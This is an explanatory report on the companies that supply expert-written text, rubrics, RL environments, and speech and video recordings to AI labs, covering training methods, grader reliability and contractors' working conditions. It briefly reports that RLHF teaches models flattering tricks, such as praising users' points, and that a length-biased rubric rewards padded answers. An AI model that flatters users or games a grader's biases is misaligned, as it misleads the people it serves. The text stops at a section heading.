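# Vendors of human-made training data and environments for AI labs, and the demand for research partners

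## Who sells training data to AI labs and how models learn from it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They buy much of their training material from outside vendors: professionals' writing, professionals' judgements of a model's answers, speech and video recordings, and simulated workplaces where a model can practise office work. The trade began with people labelling photographs for very little money. By August 2026, one vendor, Mercor, was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to company figures reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

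The following order is hypothetical, but its steps resemble those in real purchases. A lab finds that its model can pass an accounting exam but picks the wrong cells in a spreadsheet. The lab writes a specification that sets the number of tasks, the kinds of spreadsheet work they should cover, and a level of difficulty at which the current model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The vendor finds people who used to do this work for a living. One of them writes a request, such as turning a file of raw sales into a pivot table (a summary grid) of revenue by region, and works out the correct result. An engineer loads the file into a working imitation of Excel, and a scoring program compares the model's result with the expert's.

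A task consists of the request and the means of scoring it. The imitation Excel, with its files and buttons, is the environment, and the scoring program is the grader, or verifier. This pivot table is one of the examples given by Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and environment start-ups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

Before delivery, the vendor runs a current model on the tasks and checks that the scores match an expert's view of the attempts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, that for this check Mercor collects about ten attempts, scores them all, and has software and human reviewers look for scores that don't reflect the task's purpose. After delivery, the lab's model attempts each task many times, and training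 shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The lab then repeats its original spreadsheet test with fresh examples.

El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, described how more than 100 former investment bankers on OpenAI's Project Mercury wrote prompts and built financial models in Excel for $150 an hour, at an expected pace of one model a week. A reviewer sent back comments, and the bankers fixed the faults before their work went into OpenAI's systems. The formatting rules covered details such as margin sizes and italics for percentages. OpenAI said that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts. El Chmouri does not say what kind of training the work was used for, and a finished spreadsheet could be used for more than one.

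### How a model learns from bought material

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the model goes through an enormous amount of text and predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more likely. The resulting model can fluently continue a paragraph about spreadsheets, but it has had no practice opening a spreadsheet and fixing it.

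Post-training covers the stages after pre-training that make the model useful. The internet supplied the text for pre-training, but Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that nothing comparable yet exists for the newest kind of post-training. People have to build most of that material from scratch, which is why there are vendors for it. Kourabi and Patel credit 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training alone. By their account, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all grew out of one pre-trained model, GPT-4o.

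Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation. An expert or another model does a task well, such as a spreadsheet job, and the model being trained learns to predict the text record of that work, much as in pre-training. One good record of a task is enough to train on, but the model gets no information about its own mistakes because it never attempts the task itself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on comparisons instead of examples. A contractor sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second predicts people will like. RLHF gave ChatGPT its conversational manner. But people can like an answer for poor reasons. *Feeding the machine*, Dzieza and Field's 2025 report for The Verge, says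 that models pick up tricks this way, such as telling users that they have made an excellent point.

The spreadsheet order calls for reinforcement learning (RL) with automatic grading. Suppose the model tries the pivot table eight times and two results match the expert's. Those two attempts score 1, the other six score 0, and the average is 0.25. A common form of RL compares each attempt with that average, so training makes the steps in the two successes more likely and the steps in the six failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Grading doesn't require a single correct answer. For a legal memo, the grader is often another model using a rubric, which is an expert's list of what a good memo must contain.

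Labs mix these methods. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that fine-tuning suits jobs where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. A founder thought that labs behind the leaders rely on it because RL is hard to run at scale. Successful attempts from RL can also become examples for later fine-tuning. Environments can be used to test models as well as train them, but an employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times those for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

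### From labelled photographs to simulated offices

In the early 2010s, researchers showed what machine learning could do with very large collections of labelled pictures. They got the labels through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where they paid thousands of people pennies to tell dogs from cats. Self-driving cars then created a market for more labelled pictures. Scale AI, founded in 2016, ran a platform where workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones.

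OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race to match it turned preference ratings into a large business. Raters ought to know the subject they are judging, such as medicine for medical advice. Surge AI benefited from this demand. Its founder, the data scientist Edwin Chen, had spent years at Google, Twitter and Facebook receiving bad labels from vendors he dismissed as "body shops", and he started Surge in 2020 with his own savings. According to Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, in 2022 Surge relabelled a Google collection of Reddit posts sorted by emotion and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. For example, the sarcastic comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" was labelled as love. The exact share deserves some caution because Surge was selling better labels, but the error in this example is obvious.

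AI labs turned to expert tasks and environments partly because ratings were too crude a signal for professional work. Even when experts did the rating, models' answers often came to sound more expert without becoming reliable. Labs also wanted chatbots that could write code, and in early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then an automated recruiting agency about a year old, for 1,200 software engineers. OpenAI released o1 later that year, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These models showed how far trial and error against checkable answers could go in mathematics and programming. Labs then wanted checkable tasks in finance, law and medicine, which meant hiring professionals to write the criteria and engineers to build software for the model to act in.

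So the demand for experts came before the boom in environments. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody dates the move to skilled professionals to 2024, when Mercor's first big project was "deep research", an agent whose main tool was a search engine. He says imitation office applications followed in 2025. Labs were still buying the earlier kinds of data at the end of that year, according to *Feeding the machine*, and Chen regards the new forms of training as complements to the old.

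### The suppliers

The best-known expert-labour firms are Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake, Turing and Scale AI. Scale and Surge started in data labelling, and the other three started in recruitment. Handshake opened in 2014 as a job site for students and entered the data business in 2025, after established vendors asked it for graduates. Turing placed software engineers with companies until OpenAI approached it in 2022. Contrary Research dates Mercor's move from recruitment into data to 2025, after Meta had bought 49% of Scale and rival labs had begun to leave Scale, but the move began more than a year earlier, with the order for 1,200 engineers.

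These firms can supply people at short notice. Surge draws on more than a million gig workers. A founder who spoke to Barber and Denain summed up the appeal of such vendors as "they have the guys". A lab could recruit fifty tax accountants itself, but it would take longer.

Environment start-ups mainly sell software. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that there were more than 35 of them, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Fleet offers realistic copies of business software in a messy state, with sequences of tasks, graders and a way to reset everything between attempts, according to Sacra's *Frontier Labs Internalize Environment Layer*. Mechanize focuses on software engineering. Prime Intellect publishes its environments openly, while most competitors keep theirs closed.

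The expert-labour firms are moving into these start-ups' business. Surge had set up a unit for environments by September 2025, and Mercor announced its purchase of the environment start-up Deeptune in July 2026 (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).

Other suppliers already own something a lab wants. Salesforce and Slack know the unusual details of their own products better than any imitator could. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, but they do not know the terms. There is also a market for ordinary business records. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for their private code. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that when the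 founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek where the technology was heading, the friend told him to give up products and sell data.

Many companies would rather not sell their data. Foody argued in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (2025) that investment banks have little reason to help a model automate their own business, so labs hire the banks' former employees instead. He has an interest in this argument because Mercor supplies those former employees, but Project Mercury, which uses veterans of Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, is consistent with it.

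Labs also make training material themselves. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* that all the big labs build environments in-house, but also look to vendors because the work is so complex. A lab with an in-house team avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps its priorities secret. In some fields, especially AI research, the lab's own staff are the experts. Elon Musk's xAI has advertised for its own "AI tutors" since it launched, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building a team to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Labs seem happiest to outsource slow, routine engineering, such as copying hundreds of websites button by button.

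### Pure data providers and research partners

Whatever a vendor's place in the list above, how much thinking the lab expects from it depends on who decides what to make, who tests whether the product improves a model, and who bears the cost if it doesn't.

A pure data provider works to the lab's specification. In the spreadsheet order, the lab found the weakness, chose the kinds of task and will run the training, while the vendor's work ends when the tasks pass inspection. If the model doesn't improve, the lab loses what it spent on both the tasks and the computing. The computing can be the larger loss. Mechanize estimates that RL training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, though it sells carefully made tasks and so benefits from the comparison. The vendor loses later orders. 虎嗅网 reports that model developers now calculate the return on their purchases, run ablations, which compare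 training with and without a given batch of data, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess.

In the spreadsheet example, a research partner would have started work earlier. It would study the model's failures and might report that the arithmetic is fine but the model loses track of which table it is in. It would then propose tasks aimed at that fault, train a model on a sample of them, and show the lab the results from before and after. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai writes that such vendors appeal to researchers with money to explore, who often do not know what data they want and look for "thought partners". seanzcai, who offers advice and evaluations to data companies, urges them to train models on their own data before delivery, partly to answer doubts about its quality.

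Such tests shift some of the cost to the vendor, which has to pay for researchers and computing before it knows whether the lab will buy. A demonstration run on 1,800 of Mercor's legal, banking and consulting tasks used about $500,000 of computing. The evidence from such a run is also indirect. Vendors often cannot see what a lab does with their work; one founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say even whether customers used the environments for RL or to produce fine-tuning examples. A vendor without access to the lab's model has to test on a substitute. Mercor used GLM 4.7, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. A gain on that model may shrink or vanish in a stronger one that has already trained on similar tasks.

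Many firms work in both ways, so the labels describe individual orders better than companies. Mercor, for example, sometimes supplies experts by the hour and leaves the customer to direct them, which is little more than labour supply. It also makes custom tasks, as many as 50,000 a month for certain labs by Foody's account, and these orders can fit either label, depending on who does what. Finally, it sells ready-made datasets to several customers at once. Mercor decides what to make for these and, Foody says, has invested hundreds of millions of dollars of its own, but the buyer may still have to find out alone whether the data improves its model.

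## Expert-written text and judgements

Professionals write five main kinds of text for AI labs: model answers, comparisons, corrections, step-by-step solutions and rubrics. An invented request shows how they differ. A finance director tells a chatbot that her company's loan agreement limits its net debt (borrowings minus cash) to three times its annual earnings. The company earns $20 million a year and has net debt of $54 million. She wants to borrow another $12 million to buy a competitor that earns $1 million and has no debt. She asks whether the agreement allows this, and what she could do if it doesn't.

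### What the expert writes and what the lab receives

To produce a model answer, the expert writes the reply that the chatbot should have given to the director's request. The lab receives a file of requests paired with replies, which it can use directly for supervised fine-tuning. Vendors also call model answers demonstrations or "golden outputs".

For a comparison, the expert receives a request and two replies, usually from models, and picks the better one. The file contains the request, both replies and the choice, sometimes with a reason, and RLHF uses this data. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers took a median of just under two minutes to compare a pair of legal documents.

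A correction starts from a single faulty reply. Suppose the chatbot told the director to go ahead because $54 million is only 2.7 times $20 million. The expert would mark the calculation, explain that it leaves out the new loan, and rewrite the reply. The lab receives the original, the comments and the rewrite. It can also use the two versions as a comparison, since the expert prefers the rewrite.

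In a step-by-step solution, the expert writes out the reasoning as well as the result: the new loan takes net debt to $66 million, $66 million divided by $20 million is 3.3, and 3.3 is over the limit. The file keeps these steps with the final answer, so the lab can train a model on the reasoning or look for the step where a model goes wrong. Some clients want the steps written in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine drawing on interviews with more than 30 data workers.

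To write a rubric, the expert receives a request, sometimes with a few models' attempts at it, and lists what a good reply must contain and what it must avoid. Each criterion has a weight. The lab can then use the rubric to grade future replies to that request. Labs sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their models get wrong, so vendors also pay people to invent such requests, called "stumpers". One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, was trying to stump models by having them build an inventory dashboard, and she found this much harder than it sounded.

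A contractor often makes several of these products in one sitting. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist whom Dzieza interviewed, joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote sample requests, then ideal replies, then long lists of criteria for those replies, and each set took hours.

### A rubric at work

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the vendor Scale AI has professionals write rubrics. For this public test of finance and law, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion must cover only one thing, contain all the information a grader needs, and be true or false in a way most readers would agree on. Weights run from +10 for something essential to −10 for a severe error.

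The grader scores a reply by adding the weights of all the criteria it meets, including negative weights, and dividing the total by the sum of the positive weights. The rubric below applies this method to the finance director's request.

Answer A says in three sentences that she can't borrow $12 million, that the ratio would be 3.3, and that she could borrow $6 million. Answer B is two pages long, with headings. It gives the same verdict and ratio, adds that the agreement may let her count the competitor's earnings, and suggests issuing shares or asking the lender to raise the limit, but it doesn't say how much she could borrow. It also advises her to sign the purchase before speaking to the lender, which could leave the company bound to a deal it can't pay for.

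| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that borrowing $12 million would break the limit | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gives a correct ratio (3.3, or 3.1 with the competitor's earnings) | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| States the most she could borrow ($6 million, or $9 million with the competitor's earnings) | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Says that the agreement decides whether the competitor's earnings count | +6 | 0 | 6 |
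| Suggests at least two ways forward | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Advises signing the purchase before the lender has agreed | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total | | 28 | 22 |
| Score (total divided by 40) | | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Now suppose the expert is in a hurry and replaces the third criterion with "Gives thorough, practical guidance", also worth 10 points. A grader who associates thoroughness with length gives those points to answer B, which then scores 0.80 to answer A's 0.45. Another grader might find one usable figure more practical than two pages of advice, and answer A would win again by the original margin. So the ranking depends on how the grader reads the criterion, and a model trained on the first grader's scores would learn to write more like answer B.

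Scale's writers avoid such words by specifying numbers. One of their finance tasks concerns a bank that must keep enough easily sold assets during a market shock. A reply earns 10 points for "practical utility" if it gives at least three numerical early-warning triggers, and the criterion lists examples. Any grader can check this, but the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because a reply with two excellent triggers earns none of these points.

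### Why labs turned to rubrics in 2025

A computer can test whether a program runs, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or advertising copy. Dzieza reports that by early 2025 people in the industry feared that training on ratings was leading to a plateau. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write tests for other kinds of work.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows mathematically that grading a sum against its known answer is the same as using a rubric with one criterion, "matches the answer", and a weight of 1. Adding criteria with different weights extends this method to work that can be right in many ways. Rubrics can help even where a correct answer exists. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, a right-or-wrong mark contains no information about the quality of the reasoning,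 and one team got better results from combining such marks with rubrics than from using either alone.

Rubrics also save expert time, because another model can apply one rubric to thousands of replies, whereas a comparison covers only two. Foody discussed why labs need rubrics more than raw text in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, though his company, Mercor, sells many rubrics, so he has a reason to favour them. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics and that labs mostly bought from humans. A few start-ups, such as the LLM Data Company, were trying to have models write them, which Kourabi and Patel thought promising.

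### Criteria by people who have never done the job

Auriel Wright argues in *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job* that a criterion can be clear and still miss what matters. Wright, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes one of the most common failures at labs, in which an engineer or contractor spends an afternoon googling a profession and then writes its standard of good work.

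In Wright's example, such a person's rubric for a contract checks that the document exists, has the expected sections and falls within a certain word count. A senior partner would check whether the indemnification clause (a promise to cover the other side's losses) limits liability properly, whether the governing law suits the jurisdiction, and whether the other side could dispute the payment terms. A model that learns from the first rubric produces contracts that look fine to outsiders but would embarrass a lawyer. Wright would like labs to collect rankings as well as rubrics, and to get an explanation of how each rubric came about.

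Wright draws on experience, but *JudgmentBench* provides figures, which suggest that hiring lawyers to write the rubric may not be enough. Former lawyers at large firms wrote its rubrics, and other legal experts reviewed them. Yang and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for excellent, good and intermediate replies to 30 legal tasks. Then 51 lawyers judged the replies, comparing them with each other for some tasks and scoring them against the rubrics for others. The lawyers ranked the reply from the higher level first in 67% of comparisons, but in only 54% of cases when they used rubrics (with ties counted as half), which is barely better than chance. Scoring against a rubric also took more than twice as long. When the researchers compared replies of different quality on a single criterion, about three quarters of the results were ties.

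Some of the lawyers' preference may have been for length, because the better replies were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which reply was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers may have been biased towards longer replies, or careful legal work may take more words. Snorkel AI, which supplies experts to AI developers, recruited most of the lawyers, and Harvey, a legal AI company, provided the tasks and rubrics. The result supports collecting both kinds of judgement, as Wright suggests, but not giving up rubrics, because a lab can't tell from a bare preference which part of the reply was at fault.

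### How often graders agree

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Akyürek and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.59 when two experts applied Scale's finance and law rubrics to the same replies. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.62 among three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, who gave the same verdict on 81% of items. Disagreement over one heavily weighted criterion was enough to reverse the ranking in the finance director's rubric.

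AI graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. OpenAI's o4-mini reached a kappa of 0.60 with Scale's experts, and a panel of three models reached 0.69 with the analysts. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal work, found agreement of 0.59 between its AI grader and three legal experts. Labs can therefore hand most of the grading to models once an expert has written the rubric. But agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, because a model and an expert can share a mistaken idea of what matters.

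Other studies give higher and lower figures. Total scores tend to look more consistent than verdicts on single criteria because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), human graders' scores for financial models had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The graders rarely disagreed about the numbers, and most disputes were about whether another person could check and maintain the spreadsheet. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, lists a study of Swiss law exams in which experts marking AI models' answers reached only 0.49 on a form of kappa that penalizes near misses less.

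*FrontierFinance* also tested how much the rubric helped an AI grader match the experts' scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.20 without the rubric and 0.63 with it. Part of that gain was almost guaranteed, because the experts had used the same rubric.

### Recruitment, pay and supervision

Mercor uses software to interview applicants. Contrary Research describes a structured 20-minute video assessment, which the founders built in 2023 when they could no longer screen everyone themselves. One applicant, Katya, answered specific questions about her CV from a male voice called Melvin. She received an offer by email a few weeks later. To accept, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software.

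Other vendors put more weight on credentials or on a worker's record. For *PRBench*, Scale checked CVs and set qualification tests. It required a law degree for the legal tasks and, for the finance tasks, a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Prolific, a British company that began by finding participants for academic studies, has about 200,000 active participants and lets the client choose among them and set the pay. In *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White told Asplund that clients can have data back within minutes. She was promoting Prolific over managed services, which she said often take weeks or months.

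Pay varies widely, and for most professionals it is good only while a project lasts. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, and some workers make $1,000, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). A contractor quoted in that article expected never to earn as much again. Katya answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, while a large Mercor project for Meta in 2025 paid $21.

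Mercor tracks workers' hours with Insightful, a program that records activity on their computers to the second. Chris, a television writer who spoke to Dzieza, said he got a message asking whether he had been working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. The company could deduct time the software counted as unproductive. Data companies say they need such programs to record hours accurately and to catch cheating, by which they mean the use of AI.

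A finished task goes to reviewers. At Scale, a second expert edited each *PRBench* rubric and sent comments to its writer, software checked it against the company's rules, and staff inspected a random sample. Independent experts then accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This is reassuring about the listed criteria, but approving a sensible criterion is easier than noticing a missing one. Reviewing can be chaotic elsewhere. In an account published by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler described typing rubrics into an online table and queuing to talk to a reviewer in a video call that ran 24 hours a day.

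Contractors seldom know who they are working for. Managers refer to "the client", projects have code names, and confidentiality agreements bar workers from describing the work in any detail. To discuss projects online, some workers invent a second code name, such as "Poe" for a project called Raven. Nobody told Katya what her rubrics were for. Not knowing who will use a reply must make it harder to decide what matters in it.

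### Cancelled projects and pay cuts

Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank, and that newcomers replaced anyone who couldn't keep up. One of them, Katya, had been working for two days when her first project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. A later project was almost identical, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model in the same amount of time.

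These accounts come from people willing to talk to a reporter, and contented contractors may have had less reason to come forward. But the largest documented case affected thousands. In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta, citing "project scope changes". More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, and several said they had recently heard it would last until the end of the year, according to Business Insider's reporting as summarised in Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor then offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

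Mercor called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which details it disputed. In an email quoted in VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, it defended Nova as a way to offer "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". It replied to Fowler that it gives as much notice as it can when projects change. Fowler was hired and dismissed seven times on four platforms between February and April 2026, so the instability isn't confined to Mercor.

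Much of the uncertainty probably starts with the labs. White said that their demands change from week to week. Kourabi and Patel write that contracts for experts typically last at least a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with projects that end in days. The agreement with the vendor may continue while individual tasks under it start and end. A vendor that pays contractors only for hours worked can pass nearly all of the uncertainty on to them.

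### Lawsuits over employment status

Most of the lawsuits depend on whether contractors are really employees. California law presumes that a worker is an employee, with rights to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks, unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. A company that sells training data would struggle to show that making training data is outside its usual business.

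Steve McKinney, a former Scale contractor, sued the company in December 2024. His complaint alleged that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour but reduced or refused payment when a task ran past its time limit, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reported. It also alleged that software took regular screenshots of workers' computers. Scale disputed the claims but later agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement has preliminary court approval and covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, sees the payment as a sign that companies find it hard to meet the legal test for classifying workers as contractors.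 That may be right, but the settlement did not decide whether Scale's workers were employees.

Surge has faced a similar suit in California since May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers, who also sued Scale, describe unpaid training and tasks that paid nothing if a worker missed the deadline (Clarkson Law Firm, *AI Taskers and Trainers*). A suit filed in Texas in May 2026 alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, 2026). The US Department of Labor, however, dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued the company (Gazetteer SF, *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*).

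Monitoring and video interviews are also in dispute. After a data breach at Mercor in March 2026, contractors filed at least seven proposed class actions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, the contractors allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots, and that Mercor had used candidates' interviews to train AI.

### Time pressure and hidden chatbot use

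Bad working conditions could matter even to a lab that cared only about its data. McKinney's complaint against Scale links pay with data quality. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reported his allegation that Scale gave workers too little time to write safety material, including possible replies to questions about self-harm and violence. He was suing for money, and Scale denied his claims.

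The retail expert who was trying to stump models told Dzieza that her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her draft too hard for them. The lab therefore received the models' guesses about where they fail instead of the professional knowledge it was paying for. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, had it rewritten to sound more human.

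Staff at data companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep out AI-written work. Reviewers may not spot it, especially when a contractor has used a chatbot to disguise it. Some damage would be hard to see in any single file. For example, a chatbot drafting a rubric will tend to leave out the points that chatbots overlook, which are the points the lab needed an expert for.

Chris didn't use AI, but he too turned off the timer. He read instructions off the clock to look faster, and when he ran over the limit he finished the task unpaid. His data may have been as good as ever, but a manager who looked at his recorded hours would have concluded that the time limit was reasonable.

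None of these accounts includes error rates from before and after a cut in pay or time. Vendors could make that comparison, because they log both the hours and the reviewers' verdicts. White says that model developers could once take months to notice poor data but now notice it much earlier. If she is right, a vendor that cuts its contractors' pay or time too far should start to lose orders, though the contractors would probably lose their work first.

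## Voice and video data

In speech, unlike in a written answer, timing carries part of the meaning. Suppose a customer phones a delivery company, and a voice assistant reads her address back to her. If she says "mm-hm" halfway through, the assistant should carry on, but if she says "no, forty", it should stop at once. A transcript with one line per speaker leaves out when she spoke and how quickly the assistant reacted.

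A recording that can teach this has a separate audio track for each speaker and a transcript with start and end times for every word. It also has labels for pauses, interruptions and backchannels, which are the small noises such as "mm-hm" that listeners make to show they are following. Other labels describe accent and emotion, since an angry "fine" and a contented one are spelled the same. David AI, a vendor specialising in speech, supplies audio sampled at least 24,000 times a second, with speakers fully separated and notes on accent, dialect, topic and recording conditions, according to Sacra's *david ai*.

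### Why each speaker needs a separate track

Older voice assistants took strict turns. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software treated about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of the user's turn and then began to answer. This worked for short commands, but people also pause mid-sentence. A full-duplex model listens while it speaks. After OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, users came to expect a voice they could interrupt.

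One way to build such a model is to give it two parallel streams of sound, the user's and its own. Moshi, a full-duplex model from 2024, processes sound in 80-millisecond slices. For each slice, it takes in the user's speech and predicts its own next output, which is often silence. In training, one person's track serves as the user's speech and the other person's track as the correct output. The two people must be on separate tracks, because in a single mixed track the correct output would contain both voices whenever they talk at once.

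People often talk at the same time in conversation. *DuplexChat* (Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari, 2026) measured the timing of about 1,600 podcast conversations and found overlap in roughly half of speaker changes. Both people were talking 10% of the time in English and 21% in Japanese. These figures may be somewhat high because software separated the voices, and a voice that leaks onto the wrong track looks like overlap. The separation also worked less well in Japanese.

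### The shortage of two-track speech

Researchers have long relied on Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of phone calls. In 2024 Meta's researchers counted only about 3,000 usable hours in all the major public collections of spoken dialogue and called for millions of hours, according to AIM Research's *David AI Becomes the Go To Voice Data Partner*. Recording more calls means recruiting people in pairs, which is slow.

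David AI's business is recruiting speakers and recording them. It claims to have more than 10,000 hours of speech with separate speakers, five times as much as the Fisher corpus. In AIM Research's *David AI Raises $5M to Bring High-Quality Audio AI into the Mainstream*, the company said its collection was ten times the size of the next largest and covered about 15 languages.

Nakata and colleagues got their recordings from public podcast feeds instead. Their software removed music, monologues and passages with a third voice, then split the rest into one track per speaker. This produced 415,000 hours, about 40 times David AI's figure, and the English part used only about 2% of the available feeds. The English tracks separate speakers about as well as Fisher's do, according to automatic measures. Nakata and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on the tracks, so their effect on a model's performance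 is unknown.

A Japanese model is an example of how rough and careful recordings might be combined. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) describes pre-training on single-track audio that software had split into two tracks, which left no natural overlaps or backchannels. To teach the model these, the developers then fine-tuned it on 344 hours of real two-track conversations, many of which they had recorded in their own laboratory.

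The relationship between the speakers also matters. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Fisher's callers talk more or less as equals, whereas Seamless, a newer collection, has more questions and answers. An assistant needs training on question-and-answer conversations. Lu and colleagues found that models with nearly identical designs can handle quite different situations if their training recordings differ. A lab building a telephone assistant therefore has a reason to commission calls even if it already owns many podcast recordings.

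### Word error rate and what it misses

The standard measure of speech recognition compares a model's transcript with a reference, which is a correct transcript of the same words:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a customer says "No I can't come on Tuesday the fifteenth of May" and the model transcribes it as "I can come on on Tuesday the fifteenth of May". The model has deleted "no", substituted "can" for "can't" and inserted a second "on". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 30%. Each counts as one error, although the substitution reverses the customer's meaning and the extra "on" does no harm.

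A model with a 0% error rate could still be frustrating to talk to, because the measure ignores a two-second delay before each reply, a cheerful tone in answer to a complaint, and a habit of stopping whenever the user says "mm-hm". Full-duplex models therefore need other tests. According to *ConversationalVoice* (2026), one such test, Full-Duplex-Bench, covers pauses, backchannels, interruptions and simultaneous speech. This test needs the original timing on both audio tracks, so a vendor that sells only transcripts, however accurate, can't supply the material for it.

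### Four kinds of video

Apart from screen recordings, which help train agents for office work, buyers choose among four main kinds of video. One is licensed footage. A film scene of someone opening a bottle, for example, can teach a model what bottles and hands look like and how water pours. A video generator can learn this by predicting missing frames, so the buyer mainly needs a record of where the footage came from and what the licence permits.

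A captioned clip adds a description such as "a woman unscrews the cap of a plastic bottle", which links words to movements. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that models got worse at predicting a robot's movements when the captions were cut to one verb and one object. The models also did better with clips that showed one complete action than with long, unsplit recordings.

First-person, or egocentric, footage comes from a camera on the worker's head. It shows details such as how the fingers grip a bottle cap and how far the wrist turns. To learn movements from it, a model needs the position of each hand in three dimensions, the movement of the camera, and a description of the task. Software usually estimates the hand positions from the video, and makes mistakes when one hand hides the other or leaves the frame.

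In a remote-controlled demonstration, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the robot's exact movements, so the movement labels don't have to be estimated. The work is slow and expensive. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts even a low-cost control station at about $20,000. AgiBot World, one of the largest public collections, needed 100 robots to record 2,976 hours. By contrast, factory workers with cameras on their heads have recorded more than 100,000 hours for a single public collection.

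### Whether more first-person video improves robots

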